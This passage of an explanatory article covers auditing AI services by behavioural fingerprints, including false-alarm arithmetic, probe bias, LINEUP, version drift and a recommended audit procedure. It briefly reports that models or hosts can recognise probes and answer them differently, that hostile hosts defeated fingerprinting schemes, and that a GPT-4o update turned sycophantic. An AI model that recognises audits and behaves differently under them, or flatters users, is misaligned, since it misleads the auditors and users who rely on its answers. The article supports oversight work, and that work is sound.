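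Training history is harder to establish, even for an auditor who has the weights. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that, among models descended from Llama 2 7B, one measure of weight similarity was 0.998 for a model trained on another 5 million tokens but only 0.505 for one trained on another 700 billion. Using text alone, Parikh found that Palmyra X5 and Qwen3-235B were each other's nearest match, as Bruckner's census had suggested, but points out that this shows only that the two models answer alike.

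### Why most alarms can be false

Bruckner's one-word test had an equal error rate of 7.3%. Suppose an auditor applies it to 10,000 endpoints, of which 100 run a substitute model. The test detects about 93 of the substitutes, but it also flags 7.3% of the other 9,900 endpoints, or about 723. Only about 11% of the 816 alarms are correct.

The result depends heavily on how common substitution is.

| Endpoints running a substitute | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
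|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93 | 723 | 11% |
| 10% | 927 | 657 | 59% |
| 50% | 4,635 | 365 | 93% |

An alarm multiplies the odds of substitution by 12.7, which is the detection rate (92.7%) divided by the false-alarm rate (7.3%). If 1% of endpoints run a substitute, an alarm raises the odds from 1:99 to about 1:8. For half of the alarms to be right in that case, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% without any loss of detection.

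Either end of the table could be realistic. Parikh tested 96 endpoints on OpenRouter and confirmed one substitution, about 1%. Zhang and colleagues tested unofficial resellers and found that 11 of 24 endpoints failed to match the advertised model. An alarm about an unofficial reseller therefore deserves much more weight than one about an established provider.

Lilienfeld and colleagues describe the same problem in psychology. Researchers often validate a test on two groups of about equal size, one with a condition and one without. Clinicians then use the test where the condition is much rarer, so it performs worse than the study suggested. Hidden objectives may also be rare among deployed models, so a detector that works on a balanced set of honest and deceptive models could still produce mostly false alarms.

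A pass is more reassuring, but mainly because substitution was unlikely before the test. If 1% of endpoints run a substitute, about 7 of the 9,184 that pass would be running one.

### Why repeating a probe may not help

If the 723 false alarms were due to chance, the auditor could remove most of them by testing the flagged endpoints again. An independent test with the same error rates would flag 86 of the 93 substitutes and only 53 of the 723 honest endpoints, so 62% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But an honest endpoint may have failed because its provider adds a system prompt that the reference model didn't have. Retesting wouldn't remove that false alarm, because the endpoint would fail every time.

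The expected squared error of an average of $n$ independent answers has two parts:

$$\text{error}^2=b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The random part, $\sigma^2/n$, shrinks as the auditor collects more answers. The bias, $b$, comes from a fixed difference between the test and the reference, so it stays the same as $n$ grows.

Tian's experiments on long conversations show how large this bias can be. When asked for a random digit, Gemma 3 27B chose 3 in 94% of its answers in new conversations, but 7 in 77% of its answers after a long conversation. A random-number test based on new conversations therefore flagged the honest Gemma model in every long session, and an honest Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28% of them. Asking Gemma for more digits would have made the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion.

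Asking different questions makes an audit more reliable, but the gain is limited because many of the failures are shared across questions. In Bruckner's census, the error rate was 23.3% with a single question and 7.3% with all 40. If 40 such questions failed independently, a majority vote among them would be wrong less than once in 1,000 audits.

The better remedy is to collect the reference answers under the same conditions as the answers being tested. Tian's method, LINEUP, does this for conversations. At each tested turn, the auditor sends the same conversation history to the developer's official service, typically several times, and ranks the endpoint's reply among the official ones by how typical it is of the claimed model. With four official replies, an endpoint that serves the claimed model has a 1 in 5 chance of giving the least typical of the five replies, and a 1 in 625 chance of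 doing so on four tested turns in a row.

In a test on two closed models, LINEUP wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions and caught 81% of substitutes after four turns. It needed 16 official replies, which cost about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet. If 1% of endpoints ran a substitute, only about 13% of its alarms would be right, so matching the conditions doesn't solve the base-rate problem. But if its remaining errors are independent, a second audit on new turns would help, and about 68% of the endpoints flagged both times would be running a substitute.

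### Changes that affect every kind of probe

A service can change while its name stays the same. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, studied a label that OpenAI attached to some responses to identify the system that produced them. They sent the same request 69,600 times over two months, split equally among six model names. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different labels, and no label accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses. This was true even of names that include a date and are meant to refer to a fixed version.

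A model with a new label may behave as it did before. Parikh retested 14 models between a few weeks and three months after first questioning them, and their favourite answers were the same for 89% of the questions. Strong habits can therefore persist through a lot of routine maintenance. Results from more sensitive methods are more likely to change after such maintenance.

Hardware and server load can also change answers to identical requests. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, repeatedly asked a model to rank ten candidates at temperature 0. The agreement score between one day's rankings and the next was 0.78, below the 0.99 they had required. Agreement was just as low within a day, so the day's wait was not the cause. Software designed to give the same result at any batch size helped only while the server was quiet, and under heavy load disagreement rose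 8.4-fold.

Zhu and Zhang tested rankings rather than random picks and describe their task as a worst case. A model with one strong favourite should be more consistent. Even so, an auditor needs to measure the background variation in a model's answers before interpreting a small difference. *KBF* describes a probe based on random numbers and bit strings that could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same model. Such a probe is too sensitive to establish that a provider has substituted another model.

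Hidden reasoning varies between providers too. Parikh tested DeepSeek V4 Flash at 15 endpoints. The model reasoned before answering on at least 99% of calls at 11 of them, on 38% of calls at one, and on no calls at the other three. An auditor who compares two of these endpoints may be measuring the reasoning setting rather than the model.

If a model uses a tool to get its numbers from a true random number generator, the numbers carry no information about the model. Richardeau and colleagues argue that this problem is manageable for now, because services usually show users when a model runs code. An auditor would also notice an even spread of answers, but the genuine model could produce one by using a tool, so it isn't evidence of substitution.

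A library of fingerprints goes out of date as new models appear. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) points out that LLMmap's released classifier covers models from before July 2024, very few of them from Chinese companies. Matches to a fixed library can also be unstable. In Parikh's audit, the best match for each of two endpoints changed from one run to the next, so the matches could not establish which model was behind either endpoint.

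All of these problems can arise at an honest service. A provider or model that recognises a probe may also answer it differently from an ordinary request, and Tian found that most of the common probes are easy to recognise. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten recent fingerprinting schemes for proving who owns a model and found that a hostile host could defeat all of them. They didn't directly test the probes discussed here, but *KBF* also cites a study in which a cheaper model passed such checks. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that fingerprints can detect unintended changes but are much weaker as proof of identity against a determined provider.

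### What tests on people suggest

A psychology study closely parallels the difference between recognising a model and reading its dispositions. Schulz and colleagues could recognise people from the random digits they produced, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.918 from preferences for single digits alone. They checked whether people were repeating familiar numbers, such as birth dates and phone numbers, and found no sign of it. They did not test whether the digits revealed anyone's personality. Only 20 people returned for the test of whether the patterns last a week, so the evidence for that is limited.

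Projective tests try to infer personality from open-ended responses. In the best known, the Rorschach, a person describes what they see in a series of inkblots. The theory is that people reveal something about themselves when they interpret an ambiguous picture. The idea that a model might reveal its values through arbitrary choices rests on similar reasoning.

Lilienfeld and colleagues reviewed the Rorschach, the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT, in which people tell stories about pictures), and tests based on drawings of people. They found support for only a few of the scores. In research on detecting child sexual abuse, published studies reported much larger effects than unpublished ones. Woike and McAdams called the review slanted and defended the TAT in *TAT-Based Personality Measures Have Considerable Validity*.

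*The validity of individual Rorschach variables* (Mihura, Meyer and colleagues, 2013), a later analysis of 65 Rorschach scores, gave both sides some support. The scores' average correlation was 0.27 with outside evidence, such as a diagnosis, and 0.08 with what people said about themselves. The strongest scores mostly concerned thinking and perception.

In *A Second Look at the Validity of Widely Used Rorschach Indices* (2015), Wood, Garb and colleagues accepted the scores for cognitive ability and disordered thinking. They reanalysed four other scores, adding unpublished dissertations and changing some of the comparison groups. The correlation for a score meant to measure distress fell from 0.37 to 0.09, and the one for preoccupation with the body fell from 0.33 to 0.07. The other two correlations stayed about as high as before, but one rested on only three studies, and Wood and colleagues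 doubted that the other score measured what it was supposed to.

In *Standards, accuracy, and questions of bias in Rorschach meta-analyses*, Mihura and colleagues replied that their critics had found the original review unbiased and had dropped the call for a moratorium on using the test. *Can the Rorschach be Administered Remotely?* goes further and treats the claim that the Rorschach "is invalid" as refuted. The remaining dispute is mostly about which scores work and for what purpose.

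For language models, this suggests that success at identification shouldn't count as evidence about traits, and that researchers should publish failed attempts to read traits. Otherwise, successful attempts will look more typical than they are.

Unlike psychologists, AI researchers can copy a model, give some copies a trait and test every copy thousands of times. They could therefore settle many of these questions with controlled experiments.

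### The case for using fingerprints in regulation

Richardeau and colleagues designed FLIPS with regulators in mind. Under the EU AI Act, as they describe it, providers of general-purpose models mainly have to supply documentation. A regulator can request full access to a model but must show that this is necessary and proportionate, and concerns about security or intellectual property may delay it. A test that needs only ordinary text answers would avoid these obstacles, and independent researchers could use it too.

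One proposal is to test an instance thoroughly once, then look up the results wherever its fingerprint reappears. Fingerprints could also help check whether providers keep their documentation up to date, which both the AI Act and California's SB 53 require.

A fingerprint match would help an auditor decide where to look, but it would be weak evidence of compliance. Ristea and Mavroudis explain that a safety claim about a service has two parts: that some configuration passed the test, and that the service is still running that configuration. A fingerprint can only indicate how probable the second part is. FLIPS missed most instances that were not in its library, and it assumes that providers don't act deceptively.

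Probe results can become outdated quickly when a developer updates the model. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o unusually sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had evaluated it shortly before could not tell whether their results still applied.

Ristea and Mavroudis also discuss cryptographic attestation, in which secure hardware signs each answer together with a record of the exact configuration that produced it. Such a signature would be much stronger evidence than a fingerprint, but it requires the provider's cooperation and infrastructure that AI services don't yet have at scale.

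### A defensible audit

An auditor can avoid many of these errors by planning the whole test before collecting any answers from the target.

1. Collect reference answers from a deployment you trust, at about the same time and with the same settings and conversation history. Specify the provider. Parikh's original references came through OpenRouter's automatic routing, and about 17% of the answers for Mistral Small 3.2 probably came from an endpoint that later failed the audit.
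2. Run controls. Include several honest hosts of the claimed model and some models known to be different, and hide the labels from whoever scores the answers. To test for a disposition, include models with similar training but without the trait.
3. Run a pilot to measure the normal variation, then fix the threshold. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their calls would have shown that their required scores were unreachable.
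4. Use several kinds of probe that are likely to fail for different reasons. Prompts added by a provider can change a model's wording, as *AgentProv* (2026) warns, so two tests of wording may share the same error.
5. Investigate every alarm by other means before accusing anyone. If the concern is safety, run the safety tests on the endpoint itself, whether or not its fingerprint matches.

Parikh's audit shows why the last step matters. In that audit, which cost $7.20, 92 of the 96 endpoints matched the model they claimed to run. A stricter comparison with other providers of the same model flagged 22 endpoints, but 18 of them still matched the claimed model best.

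Parikh then investigated the four mismatches. The endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick gave answers most like those of Gemma 4 31B, and Maverick ranked 91st among the 94 possible matches. Its responses also identified the model as Gemma 4, and the billed number of input tokens matched Gemma 4's tokenizer. These independent signs are strong evidence that the endpoint served Gemma 4 instead of Maverick.

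The other three were less clear. An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 looked more like the older Kimi K2, but its answers were consistent with K2.5 with reasoning turned off. The endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 remained unexplained, and the Mistral endpoint was the developer's own service. An auditor relying on the fingerprints alone would have reported four substitutions, but the evidence supported only one.
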